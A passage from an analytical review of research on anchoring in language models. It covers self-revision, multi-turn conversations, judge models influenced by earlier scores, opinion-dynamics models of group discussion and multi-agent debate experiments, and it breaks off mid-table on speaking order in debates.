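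Models sometimes give contrary information too little weight. *DERELAB* (2026) tested how models revise conclusions when new facts conflict with them, and found a significant bias towards the earlier belief in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. Models may resist new facts more than an adviser's verdict because they can adopt a verdict by repeating a letter, but have to work out what a fact implies for their earlier conclusion. If so, they would accept a critic's answer too readily while responding too slowly to the critic's evidence.

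### Hidden answers and numerical estimates

A model may still be able to work out its first answer when that answer is replaced with "xx". *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) asked models to change their first answer without showing it to them. Many did so more often than after a neutral request, which suggests that they could partly infer what they had said, as one would expect if they had a latent prior. The effect was fairly weak, and the evidence is preliminary.

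Choosing between two letters also exaggerates small changes in confidence. A model whose confidence in its answer falls from 51% to 49% switches to the other letter, whereas a model estimating the number of disks in a jar could move from 240 to 245. The 39% and 85% therefore can't be converted into a weight of advice or used to predict how far a numerical estimate would move.

Jhang asked for five numerical estimates in one reply, but this is a poor substitute for a numerical version of the latitude experiment. When asked how likely it was that a keen birdwatcher drove a truck for a living, GPT-6.1 Sol listed 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%. In a separate session, it answered 2%. The five figures look like a range in ascending order rather than a first guess followed by four revisions.

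Models can also revise numerical estimates more in one direction than the other for reasons that have little to do with defending or abandoning a first answer. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026), models updated their estimates of intensive-care patients' risk of needing ventilation as new evidence arrived. When the evidence was strong, signs of deterioration produced a larger proportional change than matching signs of improvement in 67% of cases, and a smaller one in 27%. This pattern held whether the earlier estimate was low or high, and after the researchers adjusted for how much room each estimate had to move. If the models had overweighted evidence against their first estimates, they would have responded more to improvement in patients already rated high-risk, but they still responded more to deterioration.

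## Repeated self-revision and the critique of drafts

In self-revision, the model has only its own earlier answer to react to, whereas in the latitude experiment it also had an adviser's verdict. The model usually writes an answer, critiques it, and rewrites it with the critique in view, and this loop can run several times. Self-Refine (Madaan et al., 2023) made early use of the loop and showed that it could improve models' outputs.

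Later in 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models without outside feedback often failed to fix their reasoning and sometimes made it worse. Both papers tested models that are long out of date, and developers have since trained some models specifically to check and correct themselves.

The two findings are compatible, because the effect of revision depends on how often the first answer is right. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* splits the change in accuracy into two parts:

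change = share wrong at first × recovery rate − share right at first × harm rate

The recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it spoils. Llama-3.1-70B answered 89.3% of a set of yes/no reading questions correctly. Revision corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled 5.4% of its right ones:

0.107 × 0.350 − 0.893 × 0.054 ≈ −0.011

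Accuracy therefore fell by about one point, even though the model was far more likely to fix a wrong answer than to spoil a right one. At the same two rates, a model that was initially right half the time would gain about 15 points.

The study covered 29 open-weight models. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on the reading questions, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and correlation. Some of the gains were very large, but they may not reflect better reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on the mathematics problems, yet *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) reported 63.9% for the same model, without any revision, on a sample from the same collection. A length limit, a formatting error or a similar problem probably lowered the accuracy of its first answers in the revision study, and a second turn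 could fix that without the model rethinking its answer.

Unchanged answers can also overstate how strongly a model sticks to its first answer. OLMo-3-7B had exactly as many right answers after revision as before, but for 432 of the 1,319 problems, the software kept the original answer by default, without an explicit decision from the model.

In a separate test, 11 models revised the same first answers to the reading questions under five instructions, which ranged from strong encouragement to keep the answer to strong encouragement to change it. Average accuracy fell under all five, but least with a neutral request to double-check. Pressure to switch added more changes from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Because the first answers were fixed, the differences must come from the instructions or from chance, and the study gives no margins of error for them. How often a model abandons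 its first answer therefore depends partly on the prompt. Models could see the first answer in all five conditions, so the test can't separate anchoring from a lack of ability.

### People and models revising under the same rules

Tao and colleagues gave people and models the same tasks in two passes. In the first, they gave an answer and a short explanation. In the second, they saw the question again with an earlier answer, either their own or somebody else's, and decided whether to keep or change it. They received no new facts and weren't told whether the earlier answer was right.

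The first of three tasks was to read 908 film reviews and estimate the rating, from 1 to 10, that went with each. The second was to pick which of four lines of reasoning led to the selected answer, which might be wrong, for each of 709 mathematics questions. The third was to answer 250 questions about the order of events in a text. The human participants were non-experts in India, about 10 to 15 per task.

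| | Film ratings, squared error | Mathematics, % correct | Order of events, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, average | 2.431 → 1.997 | 83.0 → 88.0 | 38.2 → 40.0 |
| Mistral Large | 1.764 → 1.855 | 75.0 → 74.3 | 45.6 → 46.4 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2.011 → 2.242 | 77.6 → 77.5 | 49.2 → 48.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.594 → 2.058 | 82.9 → 81.5 | 53.6 → 54.8 |
| GPT-4o | 1.760 → 2.021 | 80.1 → 78.7 | 52.8 → 52.8 |
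| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.786 → 1.937 | 94.8 → 95.3 | 53.6 → 52.0 |

People improved on their first-pass scores by 17.8% on film ratings, 6.0% on mathematics and 4.7% on the order of events. Every model got worse at film ratings, and the models' scores on the other two tasks changed only slightly, some rising and others falling.

The human advantage is less impressive than the percentages make it look. On film ratings, people's first estimates had larger errors than any model's, and their revised estimates were still less accurate than the first estimates of four of the five models. It is also unclear whether the human averages include revisions of other people's answers, as the paper's figures on agreement between participants do. If so, part of the gain came from seeing a second opinion.

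Models changed their answers more often than people did, but their changes made the answers worse about as often as better. A larger share of people's changes helped. This suggests that the models' main problem was not clinging to their first answers.

Tao and colleagues attribute the models' losses to drift towards a latent prior, which can pull a model away from even a good first answer. The models' mathematics explanations shifted towards what the models usually write, which supports this account.

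The film ratings fit the latent-prior explanation less well. As a control, the models rated the reviews again without seeing any earlier rating. Claude's average error was 1.592 in these fresh ratings, almost the same as in its first pass, but 2.048 when it revised. Fresh ratings are the most direct measure of a latent prior, so if revision moved ratings towards that prior, the revised ratings should not be worse than both the first and the fresh ones.

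The prompt is a more likely cause. It attributed the earlier rating to another annotator, asked the models to agree or disagree, and added that they did not have to agree. The models revised much less often with a neutral prompt that asked for changes only where they found a specific error, and their accuracy fell less, though it still fell.

The control separates the effect of seeing a first answer from a lack of ability, because the same model answers the same questions with and without seeing one. On mathematics, seeing the first answer made no significant difference for four models and lowered Claude's score by two points. On questions about the order of events, it raised Claude's accuracy from 53.0% to 54.8%. That gain is statistically significant, although according to the paper's text there were no significant gains.

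Tao and colleagues argue that a model can't become less uncertain by rereading its own answer, because the answer contains no outside information. But an answerer who has not used everything in the question can improve by rereading the question. The people also did better the second time without an answer key.

### Finding an error and fixing it

A failed revision can mean that the model didn't notice its mistake or that it couldn't find the right answer. On the mathematics task, models were roughly 3 to 21 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, so they could detect some errors. On film ratings, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.6.

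Tao and colleagues then told the models whether each mathematics answer was right, without revealing the solution. Ruling out the wrong option and guessing among the remaining three would correct a third of the wrong answers on average. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41.3% of its wrong answers, Claude 37.2% and GPT-4o 33.4%. Mistral and Llama corrected about 17%, well below chance.

Below-chance correction could mean that these models anchored on the wrong answer or that they moved to another tempting wrong option. The published rates don't distinguish the two, but a count of how often each model repeated the answer it had just learned was wrong would. More precise feedback can help. According to earlier research cited in *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026), models can often correct an error when told where it is.

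In up to five rounds on the mathematics task, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 revised their own last answer, two of their own independent answers, or an answer from the other model. Nearly all the gain came in the first round, and only when the weaker model saw the stronger one's answer. The two models made different errors on about 30% of the questions. Despite these differences, repeated revision did not produce lasting improvement.

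An appendix repeats the two-pass mathematics test five times with newer models. After revision, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2's from 84.2% to 83.1%. The drop for GPT-5.2 is probably real, while the one for GPT-5-mini is small enough to be chance. GPT-5-mini also had few wrong answers to correct, so if revision spoiled just 1% of its right answers, it would have to fix 30% of its wrong ones to keep accuracy from falling. OpenAI has since replaced both models, and the appendix doesn't test film ratings, the task where revision did the most damage.

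### Reasoning after the first candidate answer

Reasoning models can revise an answer before anyone sees it. They often reach a candidate answer partway through their long written reasoning, then continue checking. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined this process in eight open-weight models, using 3,427 solutions from each to problems from five mathematics collections. Another model marked every point where a candidate answer appeared, and human checkers agreed with 94% of a sample of its marks.

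More than 90% of the later stretches of reasoning ended with the same answer as before. In most cases, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reasoning after the first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of each model's output but added only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy.

These figures don't show that the first candidate anchored the rest. A model should confirm a right answer, and one that repeats a wrong answer may be unable to solve the problem. To test for anchoring, researchers could plant a wrong candidate partway through the reasoning, or remove the model's own candidate and let the model continue.

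Kang and colleagues also trained two smaller models on solutions cut off after either the first or the sixth candidate answer. Training on the longer solutions, which included more rechecking, gave about four points more accuracy. Almost all of that gain came from better first candidates, and later checking contributed only 0.3 points.

A first impression can also affect reasoning without appearing in it. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) had reasoning models answer each question 64 times without reasoning first, to measure their initial guesses. On 30 hard competition problems, DeepSeek-R1's most common guess was right 3.3% of the time and its reasoned answer 76.7%, so its initial guesses did not determine its final answers.

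The quick guess may have made the model check more, however. The models' reasoning was 21% to 43% longer when their quick guesses were further from the reasoned answer. In one smaller model, deleting the question as soon as a first answer appeared cut the remaining reasoning by 31% to 53%, with little change in accuracy. Dang and colleagues take this as evidence that the question keeps leading the model back to its mistaken guess. But a model without the question also has less to check its answer against, so it might stop sooner for that reason.

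### Answering before the question is complete

A conversation gives a model more opportunity to anchor on a bad first answer, because it may answer before the user has finished explaining the problem. Laban and colleagues split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. The user might first ask how long Jay needs to prepare for a snowball fight, and only later mention that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60 and loses two every 15 minutes to melting. A model that answers the first question with a number has to make up the missing details.

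Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance was 39% lower when models received an instruction in pieces over several turns than when they received it all at once. In coding and mathematics, conversations where the model first attempted an answer in the opening fifth of the turns scored 30.9 out of 100 on average, compared with 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. The timing was not randomized, however, and models may wait longer in conversations that are going well for other reasons.

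A different comparison gives better evidence that the conversation itself does damage. These are the average scores on four of the tasks:

| What the model received | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces listed in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, then all the pieces restated | 66.5 | 76.6 |

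In the last row, GPT-4o receives every fact in a single message, as in the second row, but scores 14 points lower. It can evidently do the tasks, so the gap is explained by the earlier conversation rather than a lack of ability. But that conversation includes the user's messages and a good deal of extra text as well as the model's premature answers.

In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how a model's own earlier replies affect its final answer. They replayed finished conversations from the same kind of experiment with identical user messages, but replaced every earlier model reply with the word "Acknowledged". Across 2,973 conversations with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, this raised the final score by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller set, the gain was 0.069 with the single word and 0.068 when they repeated the word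 to match the original reply's length, so shorter conversations can't explain the improvement.

The average gain of 2.7 points out of 100 is small, and it combines conversations where an old reply misled the model with others where the old reply contained useful work. Li and colleagues then removed one reply at a time from 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of them, at least one removal improved the result, though some of these improvements may be chance, since they tried about six removals per conversation. Most removals changed nothing, which suggests that a few bad replies cause most of the harm.

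*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes a much larger share of failures in such conversations, between 70% and 90%, to earlier replies. The study included only problems that the model solved more than 70% of the time from a single complete prompt, which largely rules out a lack of ability. But GPT-4o assigned the causes by reading the transcripts, and an error that appears in two successive replies may look inherited even if the model would have made it without seeing the earlier reply. Li and colleagues provide better evidence because they changed the earlier replies in their replays and measured the result.

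Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, also found that removing earlier replies partly restored accuracy on mathematics problems revealed in pieces. In real conversations, they had a model flag replies from GPT-5.2 that wrongly carried over something from an earlier reply, such as code or an invented fact, and it flagged about 14% of turns. In 96 of these cases, they replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and all 96 errors disappeared. This result was close to guaranteed, since a model can't carry over code that is no longer there. In one case, GPT-5.2 apologised for the unrelated text as if it had written it, which suggests that models treat any text on their side of the conversation as their own.

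A model's old replies are especially harmful when the user changes a detail. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) describes models that kept outdated dates, budgets or room assignments in their own summaries, where they conflicted with the user's corrections. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), recent models' accuracy fell by up to roughly 30% when users made such changes, compared with a single complete request.

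Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that models go wrong because they misread what users want when a request is incomplete, rather than because they are attached to their earlier replies. Such misreading could explain why a model answers too early, but not why it does better when someone blanks out its earlier replies and leaves the user's messages unchanged.

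### Judging a draft that already has a score

Developers often use one model to score another's drafts and send those below a pass mark back for revision. When the scoring model sees the next version, the earlier score may still be in its context. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the earlier score affects the new one.

Eight models scored 20 texts from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4. They saw each text alone, with a note that it was a revision, or with that note plus an attempt number and a random earlier score below 3.99. The text itself never changed, so a difference between conditions can't reflect its quality or a model's basic ability to assess it.

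Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw the full note. The average score fell by 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but barely changed for Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B. The share of drafts that Claude passed fell by 22 percentage points.

Anchoring does not explain all of these drops. The attempt number may have contributed, and the judge can infer from any earlier score below the pass mark that somebody rejected the text. If the number itself is an anchor, an earlier score of 3.9 should lead to a higher new score than an earlier score of 1. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 on one summary, under three prompts. The last column below shows how much the new score rose for each extra point in the earlier score, which is equivalent to an anchoring index.

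| Prompt | Score without the note | Score with the note | Rise per point of earlier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.245 | 3.817 | 0.267 |
| Reason step by step | 4.458 | 3.825 | 0.506 |
| Disregard earlier scores | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.007 |

With the standard prompt, GPT-4.1 was moderately anchored, and step-by-step reasoning nearly doubled the effect. The warning removed the number's anchoring effect, but the score still fell by 0.457 points when the note was present. GPT-4.1's scores therefore seem to have depended on both the size of the earlier score and the information that the text had been through an unsuccessful attempt. These results come from one model and one text, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

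When GPT-4.1 scored a piece of creative writing, the first digit of its score was almost always 4, whatever the earlier score was. Kapetanovic and colleagues concluded that the size of the earlier score barely mattered. But GPT-4.1's scores averaged 4.36, so the digits after the decimal point could still have followed the earlier score.

The same team also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 business messages that people had sorted into three categories. An older model had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 labelled 21.6% of these correctly without seeing the old label, but only 11.3% when a note like the one above included it. Of the other messages, it labelled 167 correctly without a note, but switched to a planted wrong label on 17 of those when a note included one. A model that sees an earlier verdict may therefore miss errors it would have caught alone. The warning did help in this test, as accuracy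 on the messages that the older model had labelled correctly was 74.4% with or without the planted label.

### Favouring one's own text

A model that critiques its own draft may also rate it too generously. Kapetanovic and colleagues list this self-preference among the known biases of models used as judges. The bias is hard to measure because the draft may deserve a high rating. Comparing the model's ratings with human ratings helps, but a gap could still come from poor judgement rather than favouritism.

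Relabelling keeps the text and the judge the same, so a lack of ability can't explain the favouritism reported in *Self-Attribution Bias*.

However, models can favour their own answers even when those answers aren't labelled as theirs. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, models changed other annotators' answers more often than their own, and the difference was larger than in people, although the prompt didn't identify which answers were the models' own. The models may have recognised their own style, but a simpler explanation is that they agreed with these answers because they would have given much the same ones again. If so, hiding the author's name would remove only part of the preference, and a critic built on a different model would be more likely to object.

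## Mathematical models of how first opinions shape a group

A group can end up near someone's first answer because of commitment, an outside anchor or a shared latent prior. These causes can produce similar discussions, so researchers write an equation for each one and test how well it predicts the way agents (people or language model instances) change their opinions. In these equations, an opinion is a number, usually the probability that an agent gives to one answer.

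### Averaging, with and without a pull to the start

In the DeGroot model, which Morris DeGroot published in 1974, the only force on an agent's opinion is the pull of its neighbours, meaning the agents whose answers it can see. In every round, each agent moves part of the way to its neighbours' average opinion. Suppose two agents start at 0.2 and 0.8 and the step is 0.5. Each moves half of the 0.6 gap, so both reach 0.5 and stay there.

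If the agent at 0.8 moves only a tenth of the way each round while the other still moves half, they eventually agree on 0.7. An agent that moves less therefore has more influence on the group's answer, whether or not it knows more.

The Friedkin-Johnsen model (1990) also pulls each agent back to its own first opinion:

new opinion = (1 − pull) × DeGroot result + pull × first opinion

With a pull of 20%, the first agent moves to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.44 and the second to 0.56. In each later round, averaging takes both to 0.5 and the pull returns them to 0.44 and 0.56, so a fifth of their original disagreement remains. The gap shrinks further only if they begin a new discussion with these opinions as their starting points, as in a version of the model described in *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* (2025). A second discussion would leave them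 at 0.488 and 0.512.

A pull toward each agent's first opinion, which resembles anchoring, can protect a group. According to *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), language models distort opinions when they put them into words, and each model does so in its own way. Suppose two agents both hold an opinion of 0.5, but each message expresses an opinion 0.02 lower than its sender's. If each agent moves halfway toward the other's message every round, with no pull to its first opinion, both fall by 0.01 per round and reach 0.30 after 20 rounds. A 20% pull to the first opinion stops the fall at 0.46. In the paper's simulations, groups without the pull drifted into a confident but wrong consensus, while groups with it stayed close to where they should have been.

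In both models, opinions always stay within the range of the group's first opinions, because each new opinion is a weighted average of current and first opinions. For example, two agents that start at 0.2 and 0.8 can never reach 0.81. If language models leave this range when they debate, something other than averaging and attachment to first opinions must be changing their answers.

### The advantage of speaking first

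In both models everyone updates at once, but in a meeting people take turns. *Anchoring in Deliberations* (Hartmann and Rafiee Rad, 2018) models a group whose members each start with a private estimate. One member announces an estimate, and all the others move halfway towards it because they consider the speaker exactly as reliable as themselves. The next member then announces their updated estimate, and so on around the table until everyone agrees.

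If the agent at 0.2 speaks first, the other moves from 0.8 to 0.5 and says so. The first then moves to 0.35, the second to 0.425, and they settle on 0.4. If the agent at 0.8 speaks first, they settle on 0.6. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad proved that the first speaker always has the most influence in such a group, and their proof shows that each later speaker has half the influence of the one before. With two members, the weights are 67% and 33%. With five equally reliable members, they are about 52%, 26%, 13%, 6% and 3%.

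This happens because only the first speaker announces an unrevised opinion. Everyone else's announcement already contains part of the first one, and the listeners count that part again. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad call their agents boundedly rational, and the theorem depends on that limitation. A listener who knew the rule could work out that a second speaker who says 0.5 after hearing 0.2 must have started at 0.8, and could then correct for the double counting.

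The theorem holds if listeners give the speaker slightly less weight than themselves. For groups with mixed abilities, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad ran simulations in which members rated one another's reliability as high, medium or low and gave more weight to those they rated higher. The first speaker had an outsized influence even with a reliability of 0.6 when everyone else's was 0.9. Finer ratings weakened the effect when the first speaker was much less reliable than the rest and strengthened it when the first speaker was much more reliable. They found no established evidence of this effect in real groups, so the result shows only that turn-taking could produce it.

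A follow-up by Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy, *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, replaced estimates with rankings of three options. In simulated groups of 3 to 99, each agent moved towards every ranking it heard by an amount that depended on the speaker's randomly assigned weight. Speaking first brought the group's final ranking closer to an agent's initial ranking by 21.7% of the maximum possible distance, compared with only 2.4% for having the highest weight in the group. In groups of 51, the advantage over the last speaker was 21.7 points for the first speaker, 10.5 for the second and 4.8 for the third, which is close to the halving in the earlier theorem. But the first speaker's advantage fell to 4.7 points when agents gave their own ranking at least as much weight as the speaker's, as people taking advice usually do.

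Anchoring also made these groups look more coherent. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be placed in a line, such as from a low tax to a high one, so that everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. This rules out cycles in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C and a third prefers C to A. Discussion tends to bring preferences closer to this pattern, which supporters of group deliberation count as a benefit. Rafiee Rad and colleagues found that simulated groups came closer to a slightly looser version of the pattern, which allows ties for favourite, when the first speaker had more influence. Some of the apparent benefit may therefore come from everyone moving towards whoever spoke first.

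Collecting all opinions before anyone updates would remove the effect. Rafiee Rad and colleagues consider that unrealistic for people, who can't help being influenced while they wait their turn, but it is easy with language models because a program can hold back every answer until all are in. Many multi-agent debates already work this way, so the first-speaker theorem applies only to debates in which models speak in turn.

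### A pull towards an answer nobody gave

Pokharel and Dantu's hidden-anchor model keeps the averaging but replaces the first opinion with a latent prior, which need not lie within the range of the first opinions. Suppose both agents in the example have a latent prior of 0.9. After the first round, each is at

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58

and in the following rounds they move to 0.64, 0.70, 0.74, 0.77 and 0.80. In the seventh round they reach 0.82, higher than either started, and they continue towards 0.9. With a pull of 0.34, about the average that Pokharel and Dantu estimated from real debates, they would pass 0.8 in the fourth round.

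If the fixed point is the agent's own first opinion, the equation becomes the Friedkin-Johnsen model, and without any pull it becomes DeGroot's.

To test the equation, Pokharel and Dantu had models diagnose ten patients from their symptoms, choosing from 42 diseases. Each of three models debated each case three times, for a total of 90 runs. They fitted the equation to two runs of a case and used it to predict the changes in the third. In the table, a score of 1 is a perfect prediction, 0 is no better than always predicting the average change, and a negative score is worse than that. The last column shows how often the probability of the correct disease rose more than 0.10 above every agent's first estimate.

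| Model | DeGroot | Friedkin-Johnsen | Hidden anchor | Runs that left the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 77% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 23% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.94 | 27% |

A single case with a score of −9.43 accounts for almost all of gpt-oss-20b's poor result. Without it, the average would be about 0, still below the 0.14 that the DeGroot model scores on the same nine cases. Llama's 0.44 is also less reliable than it looks, because on its COVID case the hidden-anchor equation scored 0.81, but only −0.12 in an appendix that simulated each debate forward from its first answers.

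If a group's opinions move outside the range of its members' first opinions, the members aren't simply averaging, but this doesn't prove that a hidden anchor is pulling them. Two agents with independent evidence who are both 80% sure of the same diagnosis should become 94% sure by Bayes' rule, because each has odds of 4 to 1 and the odds multiply to 16 to 1. In one COVID run, three Llama instances started with nearly the same opinions, and the probability they gave the disease rose from 0.60 to 0.93. They may have become more confident simply because they agreed, although instances of one model have little independent evidence to offer each other.

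The prompts could also explain this. The models wrote their own probabilities, and the first prompt included a sample answer that gave the leading disease 0.40, while the later prompts had no sample. That outside number may have anchored the first answers, and the models may then have moved away from it once it was gone.

The test is also narrow, with one kind of task and only ten cases. Moving towards a latent prior didn't necessarily bring a group closer to the truth. Llama's groups ended on the right disease in 43% of runs, compared with 57% for each of the other two models.

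Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, found a similar pull and separated first opinions from latent priors more cleanly. They assigned each agent a first opinion, from complete disagreement to complete agreement with a contested claim, so its starting point did not depend on the model's own leanings. The agents then wrote posts in reply to one another, with their assigned opinions still in their prompts. Adding a pull toward a fixed opinion, which depended on the language model and the topic, reduced the error in predicting the group's average opinion by up to 88%.

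This supports a latent prior, since the agents moved towards something other than their neighbours' opinions or their own assigned ones. However, another program scored the posts by comparing them with sample texts for and against the claim. If a model's wording consistently sounds more favourable to the claim than the opinion it was given, that difference could appear in the equation as a pull.

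By contrast, *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that first opinions had a weak pull on later ones. For each of five models, the researchers assigned five instances views from strongly positive to strongly negative and had them discuss for 20 rounds what kind of person Noah is. They chose a neutral, fictional topic to limit the influence of the models' training. All the models except Mistral Large largely followed the Friedkin-Johnsen equation. The estimated pull to the first opinion ranged from 2% in Mistral Large to 18% in GPT-4o mini.

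The two findings are compatible, because a latent prior should have little effect on a topic chosen to avoid prior knowledge. The agents' weak attachment to their first opinions also comes partly from the prompt, which told them to combine the others' messages with their previous opinions. An agent that follows this instruction will behave much like the DeGroot model, whatever its natural tendency.

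### Why debate may leave accuracy unchanged

These equations describe how opinions change but not whether they become more accurate. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) argues that debate by itself does not make agents more accurate on average. In its model, an agent's belief works like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The agent answers by drawing a ball at random. After every round, it adds one ball of the matching colour for each answer it has seen, including its own.

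Suppose five agents each have six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. On average, three of their five answers will be right. In that case, each agent adds three right balls and two wrong ones, which makes 9 right balls out of 15, or 60% again. If all five answer correctly, their chance of being right next time rises to 73%, and if only one does, it falls to 47%. These gains and losses cancel over many debates. Mathematicians call a process whose expected next value is always its current value a martingale.

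Voting improves accuracy in this model. A majority of five independent agents that are each right 60% of the time is right 68.3% of the time. After one round of debate, that figure falls slightly, to 67.5%, because the agents have influenced one another and tend to make the same mistakes.

The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it sees, as when identical models all read one another's answers. Choi and colleagues' experiments mostly fit its prediction. Across seven sets of questions, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1% accuracy alone, 76.9% when five instances voted and 73.8% after two rounds of debate. The individual agents' average accuracy stayed roughly the same from round to round. On arithmetic, though, the group's accuracy fell to 67% after three rounds, compared with 81% for a single agent, which is hard to reconcile with a process that neither helps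 nor hurts on average.

In the urn model, an agent that starts with 60 right balls and 40 wrong ones hardly moves after five answers, but its expected accuracy is still 60%. If all agents are equally stubborn, anchoring on a first answer only slows the debate. It improves accuracy if agents with right answers are harder to move than agents with wrong ones, as in Dalkey's human panels, where holdouts tended to be more accurate. It reduces accuracy if agents with wrong answers are harder to move. Choi and colleagues tested an extreme version in which any agent that gave a correct answer kept it for the rest of the debate. This raised accuracy on formal logic after five rounds from 50% to 68%. The method needs an answer key, so the result shows only how much accuracy could improve.

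The argument's weak point is that agents in the model count answers without judging them. If one agent finds a mistake in another's calculation, that should influence the group more than one extra vote would. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) proves that agents improve on average if their private criticism of the answers tends to favour the truth. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for agents that give confident answers more weight, provided that confident answers are more likely to be right. It also shows that more varied starting answers raise the chance of success, because they are more likely to include the right one, but don't change how the debate then unfolds.

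In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the martingale as a limiting case. For debate to beat voting, at least one agent usually has to find the right answer when the majority has missed it, and the group has to recognise that this answer is right. Suppose the majority is right on 80 of 100 questions, and only a minority is right on another ten. If debate corrects the group's answer on five of those ten but makes it wrong on two of the 80, the group answers 83 questions correctly instead of 80.

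In their experiments, debate brought no improvement over voting with Qwen2.5-3B but a lasting improvement with the newer Qwen3-4B. In the main comparison, Qwen3-4B averaged 74.8% with ordinary debate and 71.6% with a vote over 20 answers. Most of that gap comes from 60 questions on moral judgement, where debate scored 50% and voting 30%. Across the other seven sets of questions, debate was ahead by less than one point on average.

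### When repeated answers count as evidence

Estornell and Liu's Bayesian theory of debate, *Multi-LLM Debate*, which they presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, is less neutral about what happens when agents agree. They assume that a model answers a question by first inferring an underlying idea, which they call a latent concept. The other agents' answers then change how likely each concept seems:

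weight of a concept = its weight from the question alone × how well it explains answer 1 × how well it explains answer 2 × …

Suppose a model gives the right concept a weight of 0.7 and a common misconception 0.3, then reads answers that are each twice as likely under the misconception as under the right concept. One such answer raises the misconception's weight to 0.46, three raise it to 0.77, and five to 0.93. The calculation treats each answer as independent evidence, although five copies of one model may only be repeating the same mistake.

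Estornell and Liu proved that as the number of similar answers grows, they outweigh both the dissenting answers and the question itself. With many identical agents, the leading concept almost never changes from one round to the next. The more agents share a misconception, the lower the group's expected accuracy. Adding agents is unlikely to help if they learned the same misconception from their training data.

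Estornell and Liu's proposed remedies change what agents see between rounds. One keeps only a varied subset of the answers, so that repetition counts for less, and another keeps the answers most relevant to the question. Both improved results on four sets of test questions. Because the concepts in the theory can't be observed directly, Estornell and Liu used a numerical measure of similarity between texts instead. The improvement is therefore stronger evidence for the remedies than for the theory behind them.

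The urn model and the Bayesian theory disagree mainly because one adds the influence of each answer and the other multiplies it. Adding leaves expected accuracy unchanged, while multiplying strengthens whichever view is already ahead. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes another Bayesian analysis, in which Hu and colleagues (2025) prove that debate can beat a majority vote under certain conditions. Multiplying can also push opinions beyond the range of the first ones without a hidden anchor. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by giving an agent several copies of an answer that its latent prior opposes. The Bayesian theory predicts that the agent will grow more confident in the repeated answer, whereas a strong hidden anchor would keep pulling the agent away from it.

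## Experiments on debate among language models

Most debate experiments follow the procedure in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). The agents answer separately, then read one another's answers and revise. The group's answer is usually the majority answer after the last round. Du and colleagues mostly used three agents and two rounds, and found that prompts that made the agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers. The procedure has hardly changed since then, though their models are long out of date.

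In sequential debate, agents answer in turn, after reading everything said before them. With three agents and four rounds, only the first of the twelve answers is independent, whereas a simultaneous debate starts with three independent answers. An early answer in a sequential debate can therefore affect the other agents' first answers as well as their revisions.

### What the first speaker gains

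In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) measured this effect in teams of one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one. The stronger model spoke either before or after the other two. The experiment covered 798 multiple-choice questions and ten pairings drawn from seven models, with four rounds per debate. Each model also answered every question alone. When the two models gave different answers alone and the debate ended on one of those answers, Xu and colleagues counted the model that had given it as the winner.

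| | Stronger model speaks last | Stronger model speaks first |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements won by the stronger model | 58.8% | 79.8% |
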